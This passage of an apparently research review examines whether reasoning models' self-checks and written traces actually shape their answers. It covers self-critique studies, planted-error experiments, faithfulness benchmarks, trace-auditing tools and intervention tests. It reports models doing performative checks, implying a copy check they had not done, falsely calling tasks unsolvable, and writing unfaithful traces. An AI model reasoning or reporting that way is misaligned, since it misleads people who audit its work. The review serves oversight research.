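Jiang and colleagues also tested how stable the correct solutions were by cutting each one off partway and having the model finish it 100 times. Continuations of first solutions ended in a wrong answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 18.2% for later solutions. They take this as a sign of hidden instability in the later solutions. That may be right, but problem difficulty could also explain the gap, because a third or fourth solution exists only for problems on which the model kept going, and those are probably harder.

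### Critiques that change nothing

Many developers ask a model to criticise its own work in the hope of a better answer. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that this backfired in three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B), none of them a reasoning model. Advani collected 10,734 traces on arithmetic word problems, multi-step factual questions and school science. One prompt told the model to critique its reasoning and correct it if necessary, and another told it to verify each step before moving on. Three language models scored every step as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average was the trace's score.

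Self-critique lowered the average score by 0.14 standard deviations and verification by 0.15. The largest drop was 0.33. Advani attributes this to "pseudo-reflection", meaning that small models can't inspect their own reasoning, so when prompted to, they write text that looks like reflection and invent wrong justifications.

The drop in quality is small but fairly consistent, appearing in 78% of the conditions. The explanation has less support. Advani points out that with self-critique, fabricated information rose from 25.2% to 27.2% of the flawed steps and invalid inferences from 14.3% to 16.7%, while calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1%. But because these are shares of all flawed steps, a critique that only removed some calculation errors would also raise the other shares. In these data, asking for reflection did not help the models, but it is unclear whether it led them to invent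 anything.

Larger models also struggle with this, at least on open-ended work. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The models had to write four questions at a time without reusing existing ones. Only 59 of their first 256 attempts were valid. After each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice, and tried again with that advice in the prompt.

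The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. This rise alone doesn't show successful self-correction, because only the failed questions got a second attempt, so any lucky replacement counted as a gain. Weatherhead and colleagues therefore included a condition where the model replaced the failed questions without advice from its critique. This did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. A full explanation of the failure did modestly better on average, but in six of the eight models the difference was not statistically reliable.

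Of the second attempts that failed, 85.36% failed in the same way as the first attempt. Much of this overlap would occur by chance because a few kinds of failure dominated, and 74.69% still matched when the researchers shuffled the failures at random. After a critique, models were therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to repeat a particular mistake than chance would predict, whereas a useful critique should have made them less likely to repeat it.

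In one trace, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but wasn't part of these tests, when in fact it is a standard item. On its second attempt, it defended that choice and submitted the riddle again. The model had mentioned the rule against copying, which a reader who didn't know the test could easily have taken as proof that it had checked for copying.

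### Changes of course, and answers that stay put

Sometimes a reflecting model announces a new approach to the whole problem, not just a recheck. DeepSeek's "aha moment" is the famous example. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million traces for such changes of approach. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, saved copies at regular intervals, and gave each copy mathematics problems. They also gave the smallest model cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had switched strategies partway through.

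It found a shift in 6.31% of traces. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of the traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without. That gap is misleading, because the sliding-block puzzle produced by far the most shifts and the model solved almost none of those puzzles, with or without a shift. In mathematics alone the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points between traces on the same problem. In crosswords, traces with a shift were correct more often, at 20.1% against 9.6%, but the difference was not statistically reliable after accounting for the individual clues.

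Spontaneous changes of approach did not help these models with mathematics, but they may not have done harm either. A model may be more likely to change its approach when the current one is going badly, which would make the shift a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro favour this reading. They also checked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, where shifts were again rare and brought no consistent benefit.

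Prompted reconsideration did better. After the model had answered, the researchers ran it again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Luck is a poor explanation, because the model reconsidered every answer, not just the wrong ones, so random changes should not have raised the average. Still, there were 23,500 changes from right to wrong, compared with 50,574 from wrong to right. Telling a model to look for a mistake may well lead it to report one in correct work. On crosswords, the two kinds of change almost cancelled out, with 5,380 corrections and 5,004 new errors.

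A trace can also end with the same answer that the model would have given without reasoning. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked models for an immediate answer and then asked the same question again with full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro (a broad academic test), 36% on DetectBench and 62% on MuSR (which uses long stories). A model with 80 billion parameters had similar rates of 32%, 35% and 59%.

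On two of the three tests, most wrong first guesses changed after reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that traces have no effect on the answer. Some final answers also match the first guess by coincidence, especially when a question has few options. But on MuSR, more than half of the wrong guesses were unchanged after a full trace, so the deliberation in those traces did not correct them.

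A model can be a poor judge of whether its own revision was an improvement. Shen and Yao tested Qwen3-8B on cases where a confident answer partway through the trace differed from the final one. They removed the labels and balanced the order of the two answers. The model picked its later answer more than 95% of the time. When the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in none of the MuSR cases and 6.7% of the MMLU-Pro cases.

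### Why counting "wait" is a poor measure

Counting words like "wait" and "hmm" is the easiest way to look for self-checking, but the frequency of "wait" depends heavily on a model's training data, as the first section described. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested what happens to self-checking when such words are removed. Their list of markers included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and plainer words such as "let" and "maybe". In one condition, they prompted the model to avoid these words. In the other, they set the words' probability to zero so that the model could not write them.

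The larger of the two models tested, with 7 billion parameters, still verified its work in many traces when the software blocked every marker word, such as "wait". GPT-5.4-mini classified the traces. In one trace with the markers blocked, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem. Telling the model to avoid the words was less effective than blocking them, and in some settings the instruction to avoid "wait" made the model write it more often.

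Yu and colleagues also report that the ban often left accuracy unchanged or improved it. With the words blocked, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of varied reasoning tasks but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school arithmetic. These results are weak evidence that the rechecks were useless, because the researchers stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. Kang and colleagues found that the same model needs an average of 7,259 tokens to reach its first candidate answer on AIME 2024. Under a limit that tight, a ban could raise scores just by letting more traces finish.

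Counting words like "wait" therefore misses checks that are phrased differently, and it includes every "wait" that leads to no check or revision. The shift rate in *The Illusion of Insight* has a similar weakness, because the detector required an explicit cue and would have missed an unannounced change of plan.

It is better to count revisions than hesitations. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and GPT-4o labelled what the model did in each trace. On the same problem, traces that expressed uncertainty were no more accurate than traces that didn't. Traces where the model revised an earlier step were 27 points more accurate than the others. GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling, so it may have been more likely to label a revision in a trace that ended correctly. Even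 so, the difference between doubting and revising is large. Correcting a step also seems to be a better sign than abandoning the whole approach, given the poor result for changes of strategy, although the two studies used different models.

### Is a confirming check still a check?

A model whose first answers are right 95% of the time should confirm about 95% of them, so a high rate of confirmation is not evidence that its checks are fake. Kang and colleagues' headline figure can't distinguish working checks from empty ones, because the two look the same when the first answer was right, as the pens trace showed.

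Researchers can tell the two apart by planting an error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model corrupt them (by changing 1.5 to 15, say, or × to ÷), and let the first model continue as if the text were its own. These are some of the results on school arithmetic:

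| Model | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with the error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, while Nemo and Llama are not. R1 recovered from nearly every planted error, and Nemo almost always followed the corrupted text to a wrong answer. But Llama often recovered despite having no special training for long traces, and it sometimes explicitly corrected the altered number.

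von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger version with nine open-weight reasoning models. They interrupted each trace at five different points with one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from every interruption. In most cases nearly all problems still came out right in at least five of the eight continuations. Small models and early interruptions did worst. Recovering from a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

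Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an interruption and faded within about five sentences, so they were at least responding to something. When von Recum and colleagues instead paraphrased the trace so far in a more assertive style, the models kept that style, expressed less doubt and lost accuracy more consistently than after any other change. The word "wait" does not produce recovery by itself, though. Adding it right after a planted wrong step improved recovery by less than one point on average, compared with up to 20 points when the interruption had sent the model off on an unrelated topic.

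So reasoning models can check their work, and some of their confirmations must be useful. Yet the same kind of model that recovers from almost any planted error rarely repairs its own wrong answers on hard problems. One reason for the difference is that von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so each model had a correct approach to return to. Silver and colleagues also concede that their planted errors may have been unnaturally easy to spot.

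The more likely main reason is that a model finds its own mistakes plausible. A misplaced decimal point from another model stands out, but if the model misread the question and its reading seemed right the first time, it will tend to seem right on review. Shen and Yao found that when a model answered the same question 20 times and the majority was wrong, the wrong answers often converged on a single option. How well a model recovers from planted errors is best treated as an upper limit on how well it catches its own.

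A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in the written trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often gave a correct final answer after a planted error had corrupted the trace. An auditor who read only the trace would see an uncorrected error and might wrongly conclude that the model had not detected it.

However, a model may detect an error without fixing it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether its trace was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, the probe would rank the correct one higher about 95% of the time. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for incorrect ones. Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the internal signal to fix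 the detected errors, but failed.

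## How people and software read traces for patterns

Auditors can read a collection of traces and count how often well-defined patterns appear. Anyone with raw traces can do this, and it usually comes first because somebody has to notice a pattern before anyone can test it. An auditor can establish by reading that a trace contains an announced correction but no actual change, but needs the interventions in the next section to learn whether a sentence affected the answer.

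Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a detailed procedure for analysing logs in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They come from METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several other organisations. The paper is mainly about logs of AI agents, but most of its advice also applies to reasoning traces.

### Choosing traces and cutting them into steps

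A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common a pattern is, but finding rare patterns this way is slow. Dubois and colleagues also recommend choosing some traces deliberately, such as very long ones, failures, and those from problems where repeated attempts scored differently. Wrong answers are especially useful for finding fake self-refinement, because their traces can show a recheck that left an error in place.

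An auditor who oversamples traces with wrong answers has to correct for this when estimating how common a pattern is across all traces. Suppose 10% of a model's traces end in a wrong answer, and the auditor reads 50 of those and 50 that end in a right one. Fake self-refinement appears in 30 of the wrong traces and 5 of the right ones, which is 35% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the model's traces gives an estimate of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

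The auditor then cuts each trace into steps. Of the tools described later in this section, ReTrace cuts at line breaks, ReasonDiag at sentences, and ReasoningLens at phrases such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". The choice changes the counts. The pens trace has six lines, but a program that cuts at "wait" would cut it into two steps, lines 1 to 3 and lines 4 to 6. Such a program would also miss checks that begin without a hesitation word.

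For fake self-refinement, the natural unit is a passage that starts at a stated check or correction and ends where the trace turns to something else. The auditor should set these boundaries before labelling anything, so that the labels can't influence them.

### Reading without a checklist

On the first reading, readers note anything odd and where it occurs, without using categories. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, or looking at about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. To judge a recheck, a reader also needs to see the line the model claims to be rechecking, which may be hundreds of lines earlier.

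Having more than one reader helps because people look for different things. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace containing errors. One began by asking whether the plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

An example from Dubois and colleagues shows why this stage should come before any counting. Models had done worse than expected on a set of security challenges, and readers noticed that some agents declined to take key steps. The researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed clear refusals that used other words. Later they found agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. Auditors should likewise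 expect to revise their categories and then relabel the earlier traces with the final version.

### A rubric for fake self-refinement

A codebook, or rubric, is the written set of definitions that readers use to label traces. Dubois and colleagues advise putting everything that determines a label in the rubric, along with examples of what does and doesn't count and an "other" category for unforeseen cases.

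The rubric below covers the four forms of fake self-refinement from the previous section. The reader needs the question, the correct answer and the whole trace. For each passage where the model claims to check, correct or improve earlier work, the reader asks whether the earlier work was right and whether the model changed it.

| Earlier work | What the passage does | Label | Fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
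| Wrong, now right | Replaces 74 with 84 | Real correction | No |
| Changed, and now wrong | Replaces 84 with 74, or 74 with 76 | Failed change | No |
| Right, unchanged | Tests 84 by a different route, such as 70 + 14 | Independent check | No |
| Right, unchanged | Repeats "12 × 7 = 84", or just declares it correct | Repeated derivation | Yes |
| Right, unchanged | "Fixes" a 74 that the trace never contained | Invented error | Yes |
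| Wrong, unchanged | Tries a different route but misses the mistake | Missed error | No |
| Wrong, unchanged | Repeats the derivation or claims a fix, and 74 remains | Kept error | Yes |
| Wrong, unchanged | Says the multiplication needs checking, and doesn't check it | Empty critique | Yes |
| Anything else | The reader describes it in a note | Other | Undecided |

Some rules help with difficult cases:

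- Readers label what happens to the earlier work, whatever words the model uses. A "wait" that leads to no claim of checking or correcting gets no label.
- They judge only the work that the passage refers to. Lines 4 to 6 of the pens trace therefore count as an independent check of the multiplication.
- They quote both the passage and the earlier line. If they can't find the earlier line, the label is "invented error" when the passage describes a specific mistake, and "other" when it doesn't.
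- A different route has to be capable of exposing the mistake. Splitting 12 into 10 and 2 counts, but rewriting 12 × 7 as 7 × 12 doesn't.

The rubric leaves out "performative" and "decorative", because a reader can't confirm either label from the text alone.

### Agreement, counting and a comparison

At least two people should label the same passages independently and in random order. They shouldn't know which model wrote the trace, what the auditor expects to find, or how any software has labelled it. The auditor then measures how far their labels agree.

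Simple percentage agreement looks too good when a pattern is rare. Suppose two readers each label 10 out of 100 passages fake, and 6 of these are the same passages. They agree on 92 passages, since they also agree that 86 are not fake. But if each had picked 10 passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

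Here κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is mediocre, so the readers should work out why they disagreed, clarify the rubric and test it on new passages. They should report the κ calculated from their labels before they discussed them.

Since most rechecks follow correct work, errors that survive a recheck are best reported as a share of the passages that recheck wrong work. A single trace with 40 pointless rechecks can dominate a total count of fake passages, but it counts only once in the share of traces with at least one fake passage.

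Finally, the auditor needs a comparison. If 30% of rechecks are judged fake, traces from another model on the same problems would help show whether that rate is unusually high. It also helps to mix in passages known to be real corrections, such as recoveries from the planted errors in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. If readers often label those fake, the 30% is probably too high. A later section covers how well people judge traces more generally.

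### Giving the rubric to a model

No team can read a million traces, so auditors often give the rubric to a trace reader, a language model that applies it to each trace. Dubois and colleagues warn that some trace readers continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and that others reported content that wasn't there. They recommend telling the trace reader clearly that its job is to grade, splitting up long transcripts, and requiring it to quote the relevant lines and explain its grade before it gives a label.

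The auditor then compares the software's labels with human ones, including on traces where the software found nothing. Precision is the share of the software's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only if both are high. Dubois and colleagues' refusal detector reached an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples, but refusals are fairly obvious, and only one researcher labelled the samples. Fake self-refinement will probably be much harder to detect, because the trace reader has to work out whether the earlier step was right.

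Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, searches and clusters transcripts. Its refinement feature helps a user turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model can apply. Its users mostly study agents, though Transluce reports that some have used it to spot anomalies in long reasoning traces.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a way to make transcript analyses easier to verify by writing them as scripts, called analysis plans, whose steps people can inspect and rerun. In an example from Transluce's documentation, a query selects 100 transcripts, a model reads each one separately, and another call to the model groups the results. Users can require the software to wait for their approval before each reading step.

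Docent's best-known result comes from InterCode, a benchmark that tests agents on interactive coding tasks. Docent showed that GPT-4o was trying to use software packages missing from the test environment. When Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. This is a good example for audits because Transluce acted on the pattern and measured the result, although the fault was in the environment, not in the model's reasoning. Docent also found that after repeated failures GPT-4o wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts" and tried to "re-examine for latent conceptual derivation". Under the rubric above, this text would be a strong candidate for an empty critique.

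### Redrawing the trace

Other tools make the trace easier to navigate and leave the judgement to people. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the lines of DeepSeek-R1's traces into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, refining and verifying it, and giving the final answer. It shows them as either a timeline, where longer phases take up more space, or four large blocks. Users can click from each phase's summary to the original text.

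Eighteen people tried both views and the raw text, using a different problem each time. The views helped most with estimating how much of a trace the model had spent on verification. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with either view, but the tool displayed the share on screen. Participants also summarized the model's strategy somewhat better with the views, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for raw text. Compared with raw text, they found the timeline easier to use and the blocks less demanding, but neither view made them significantly faster.

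The views did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. Participants were right 17 times out of 18 with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, so the problems were too easy to show a benefit. When asked at which step the model became confident, 13 were right with the blocks, 11 with raw text and 8 with the timeline.

ReTrace can mislabel rechecking as correction, which is a concern for anyone auditing self-refinement. Its scheme distinguishes "Correction", which fixes something, from "Re-examine", which rechecks earlier work without progress. In one of Felder and colleagues' examples, R1 works out that Betty needs another $5 for a wallet, recalculates the $5 and rereads the question. The tool labels these passages "Correction", though nothing in them changes, so someone who relied on the labels would count several corrections where there were none. The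 scheme may have encouraged this mistake by listing "Let me recalculate that part" as a typical sign of a correction.

Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, looks for errors as well as structure. A language model classifies each sentence by its function, such as planning or computing, and identifies the earlier sentences it depends on. The software checks factual claims against web searches. It also translates logical steps into formulas and uses the theorem prover Z3 to test them for consistency. Users see the trace as a row of circles, with red arcs running from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. A second view groups the steps into sections and connects each step to its premises.

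Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so the ratings don't show whether the tool helped people find more errors. One participant traced the answer to a question about baseball statistics back to a figure that the model had introduced with "but I'm not sure" and later repeated as if it were established. This pattern is useful for auditors to look for and easy to miss when the two statements are far apart.

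Another participant followed the red arcs in an arithmetic trace to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. When impossible values appeared later, the model repeatedly adjusted other digits. Chen and colleagues describe several of these attempts as successful self-correction, but the tool still showed the final answer as depending on an error. Under the rubric above, an adjustment counts as a real correction only if it replaces a wrong value with the right one.

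Chen and colleagues also tested the error detector on 13 traces in which ten people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. Its average recall was 0.801, but its average precision was 0.306, meaning that on average about seven in ten flags in a trace were wrong. In one trace with 154 checkable sentences, only about one flag in twenty was right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt had lower recall (0.658) but higher precision (0.432), which gave it a better F1 score. Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm because users can check the flags. That is reasonable for a person studying one trace, but the flags are far too unreliable for counting errors across thousands of traces.

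### An automatic auditor

*ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the diagnosis. It first separates the steps that direct the search for a solution (decomposition, backtracking and validation) from those that do the detailed work (recalling knowledge, carrying out procedures and stating interim results). An automatic auditor then reads the trace in parts while keeping a compressed record of earlier parts, calls external tools in uncertain cases, and suggests fixes. It can also combine many traces into a profile of how one model tends to reason.

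The auditor looks for five kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues built a test set called LensBench and ran the auditor on it with five different language models. The table gives the range across those models, in per cent:

| Error | What it covers | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | Repeated checks, loops, needless elaboration | 81.7–88.7 | 80.6–87.2 |
| Safety | Harmful content or leaks of sensitive information | 84.8–97.0 | 89.9–98.5 |
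| Knowledge | False or misused facts and definitions | 33.3–66.7 | 39.0–65.1 |
| Logical | Contradictions and conclusions that don't follow | 25.9–48.2 | 34.6–60.3 |
| Formal | Mistakes in arithmetic, code or notation | 41.9–86.0 | 46.2–86.0 |
| Overall | | 63.2–79.7 | 66.3–82.3 |

Even the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, missed more than half of the logical errors, a serious weakness that the overall F1 doesn't show. These are often the errors an auditor most needs to find. The model was much better at spotting overthinking, the category closest to repeated derivations in the rubric above.

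These scores may also be too optimistic. The errors in LensBench were planted, and as in the previous section's experiments, planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. GPT-5.4 removed traces that already seemed to contain errors, then rewrote parts of the rest to add new ones. People reviewed the results and kept 130 traces, discarding any whose errors were ambiguous or impossible to identify from the text.

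One LensBench trace works out the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. GPT-5.4 inserted a wrong formula that gives 5/8, but the trace still ends with the correct answer, 1/4. To a reader, this looks the same as the silent error correction that Barez and colleagues describe, but the model that wrote the trace never made the mistake. LensBench can therefore test whether software finds a bad line, but it provides little evidence about how models handle their own errors.

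### Matching human labels of faithfulness

Faithfulness is harder to label than an arithmetic mistake. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning separately labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful, discussed disagreements and low-confidence cases, then cross-checked each other's labels. They discarded any cases they couldn't resolve.

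Shen and colleagues report a final κ between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. This shows that the experts could reach a consensus, but not that two people would independently give the same labels.

The experts could see only the text, so they relied on eight visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipped steps, at 24%, and selective explanations, at 20%. A skipped step is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since the model may have done it internally and left it out for brevity. The experts called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, but a wrong answer may also lead readers to look harder for faults.

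Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic detectors with these labels. The best was generally a language model prompted to judge the whole trace. Its F1 was between 65 and 79 on traces from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but between 42 and 71 on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces. Part of the drop is probably because there were fewer unfaithful traces to find, which tends to lower F1. But that can't explain all of it, because on the questions about misconceptions, random guessing scored the same for Qwen and Gemini, while the judge's F1 was 76 for Qwen and 51 for Gemini.

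Methods that alter the trace and check whether the answer changes usually scored lower, and Shen and colleagues conclude that these tests work only when they target critical steps. But the comparison favours methods that read the trace, because they can pick up the same signs in the text as the experts did. A test that alters the trace measures something the experts couldn't see, so when its result disagrees with their label, the label may be wrong. Shen and colleagues leave to future work whether the visible signs match how a model really decides. Until that is known, the benchmark is best treated as a measure of how well software imitates careful human readers.

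### When text that looks like reasoning sways the judge

A trace reader may also give credit for the appearance of reasoning. To measure this, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called THEATER, described in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. They asked 17 models to choose the better of two answers and inserted text that added no valid reasoning. Some insertions were short cues between the answers, such as "wait wait" or "Let me think". Others came after both answers and argued for the wrong one with a bare claim that most experts preferred it, a few steps of bad reasoning, or a fake change of mind.

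The short cues lowered accuracy by up to 15% on the most vulnerable sets of subjective questions, and usually by 2% to 9% on factual ones. Reasoning models changed their choices more often than standard models, by about 10 percentage points on average. In a small test with 100 history questions, inserting "let me think" reduced o1-mini's accuracy from 77% to 67% and GPT-4o's from 89% to 88%, but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 77% to 81%.

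It is less certain that the models were responding to the appearance of *reasoning*. In the tests with short cues, the wrong answer always came second, directly after the cue, and no test put neutral text in the same place for comparison, so any interruption might have drawn attention to the second answer. The models also ran with some randomness, so some choices would have changed without a cue. Among the longer insertions, the bare appeal to experts misled the models most and the fake change of mind misled them least, which looks more like deference to authority than susceptibility to elaborate reasoning.

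The result should still worry anyone who uses a trace reader, because real traces are full of phrases like "wait" and "let me think". Warnings in the prompt only partly solve the problem. On chemistry questions, prompts that warned models about such cues or told them to reflect raised accuracy by 6% to 10% when the inserted text was a short cue. On subjective questions they mostly failed, and telling reasoning models to reflect sometimes lowered accuracy by as much as 8%.

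THEATER's models compared answers and did not grade traces, so auditors need to test their own trace readers. They can make two copies of each passage that people have labelled as a repeated derivation, adding "Wait, let me verify this carefully" to the start of one and a neutral sentence of the same length to the start of the other. If the trace reader labels more of the "wait" copies than the neutral ones as independent checks, its labels depend partly on the wording.

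## Testing whether a written step affects the answer

Auditors test whether a step affected the answer by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. This requires a model that can continue from an edited trace, which in practice means an open-weight one.

The table shows how five such tests apply to the pens trace if the model still answers 69 each time. A forced answer is what a model gives when someone cuts its trace short and makes it answer immediately.

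| Test | Applied to the pens trace | What an unchanged 69 shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace and force an answer | Stop after line 3 | The model can reach 69 without lines 4 to 6 | That it would ignore those lines if they were there |
| Alter a number | Change 84 to 74 in line 2 and cut the trace there | The wrong number did not carry through to the answer | Whether the model ignored line 2, noticed the error or got 84 elsewhere |
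| Delete a step | Remove line 5 | The model can reach 69 without the text of line 5 | That it does not do the same calculation internally, or write it again later |
| Resample | Discard everything from line 4 and generate 100 new endings | What the model would otherwise write leads to the same answer | That the content of line 4 is idle, since the new endings may repeat it |
| Insert text from another trace | Replace line 5 with a line about a different problem | The model did not need the words of line 5 | That it would also resist a plausible wrong line |

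Deleting a step also shortens the trace, which can itself affect the answer, as the experiments with dots showed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting text of the same length in its place.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct traces from Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, cut the trace there and let the model continue. They sorted 21,238 continuations by outcome. In error propagation, the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer. In self-correction, it pointed out the problem and recovered. In silent bypass, it reached the right answer without mentioning the problem.

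Errors propagated in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 22.3% on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%. Written steps therefore seem to constrain the answer more when the task is hard for the model, which fits the theory in the first section.

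Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to the task and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. These figures probably understate how much the kind of edit matters. On the multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, altering numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while editing the wording did so at most 24.2% of the time. An auditor who tried only wording edits would have concluded that the steps mattered much less.

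The two kinds of recovery, self-correction and silent bypass, are also hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu had a language model label the continuations using four versions of its instructions, and the share of recoveries it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed 97.4% of the time, and they often saw a bypass where the model had reported a self-correction. The error-propagation figures are much more reliable, because they depend mainly on whether the final answer is wrong.

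Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so that the trace "carries no signal". Silent bypass shows that a wrong step did not mislead the model, but the model may still have read the step and rejected it without comment. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* tested this possibility by removing the question, so that the model had only a corrupted trace to work from. Models, especially larger ones, could still reach the right answer, which they can't have done by discarding the trace and solving the problem afresh.

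### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues designed the True-Thinking Score to avoid mistaking redundant steps for decorative ones.

Let y* be the answer the model gives after its full trace, whether or not it is correct. To test a step, the auditor cuts the trace just after it, adds "The final result is", and records the probability that the model assigns to y*. The auditor does this four times, once for each combination of the step being original or altered and the earlier steps being original or altered. Altering a step means shifting its numbers by up to 3 in either direction. If the step under test has no numbers, the auditor deletes it instead.

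Write P(c, x) for the probability of y*. Here c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are corrupted, and x is 1 for the original step and 0 for the altered one. Then:

- Necessity effect: N = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)
- Sufficiency effect: S = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)
- True-Thinking Score: ½ (|N| + |S|)

Suppose an auditor tests line 5 of the pens trace, which recalculates 84 as 70 + 14, and gets these invented probabilities for the answer 69:

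| Earlier steps | Line 5 original | Line 5 altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Corrupted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. Line 2 already supplies the 84, so a necessity test alone would give 0.02, and line 5 would appear to have almost no effect. But when line 2 is corrupted, line 5 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.70, so the model can use it. If the model ignored line 5, both probabilities in the bottom row would be about 0.20 and the score would be 0.01.

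The score uses absolute values, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer can score as highly as one that supports it. It also averages the two effects, so a step can't score above 0.5 unless it has some effect in both conditions.

Zhao and colleagues scored reasoning steps from eleven open models, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, on mathematics problems ranging from school arithmetic to AIME. On AIME, steps from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces had an average score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout the traces, although later steps tended to score higher.

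They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, so the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B.

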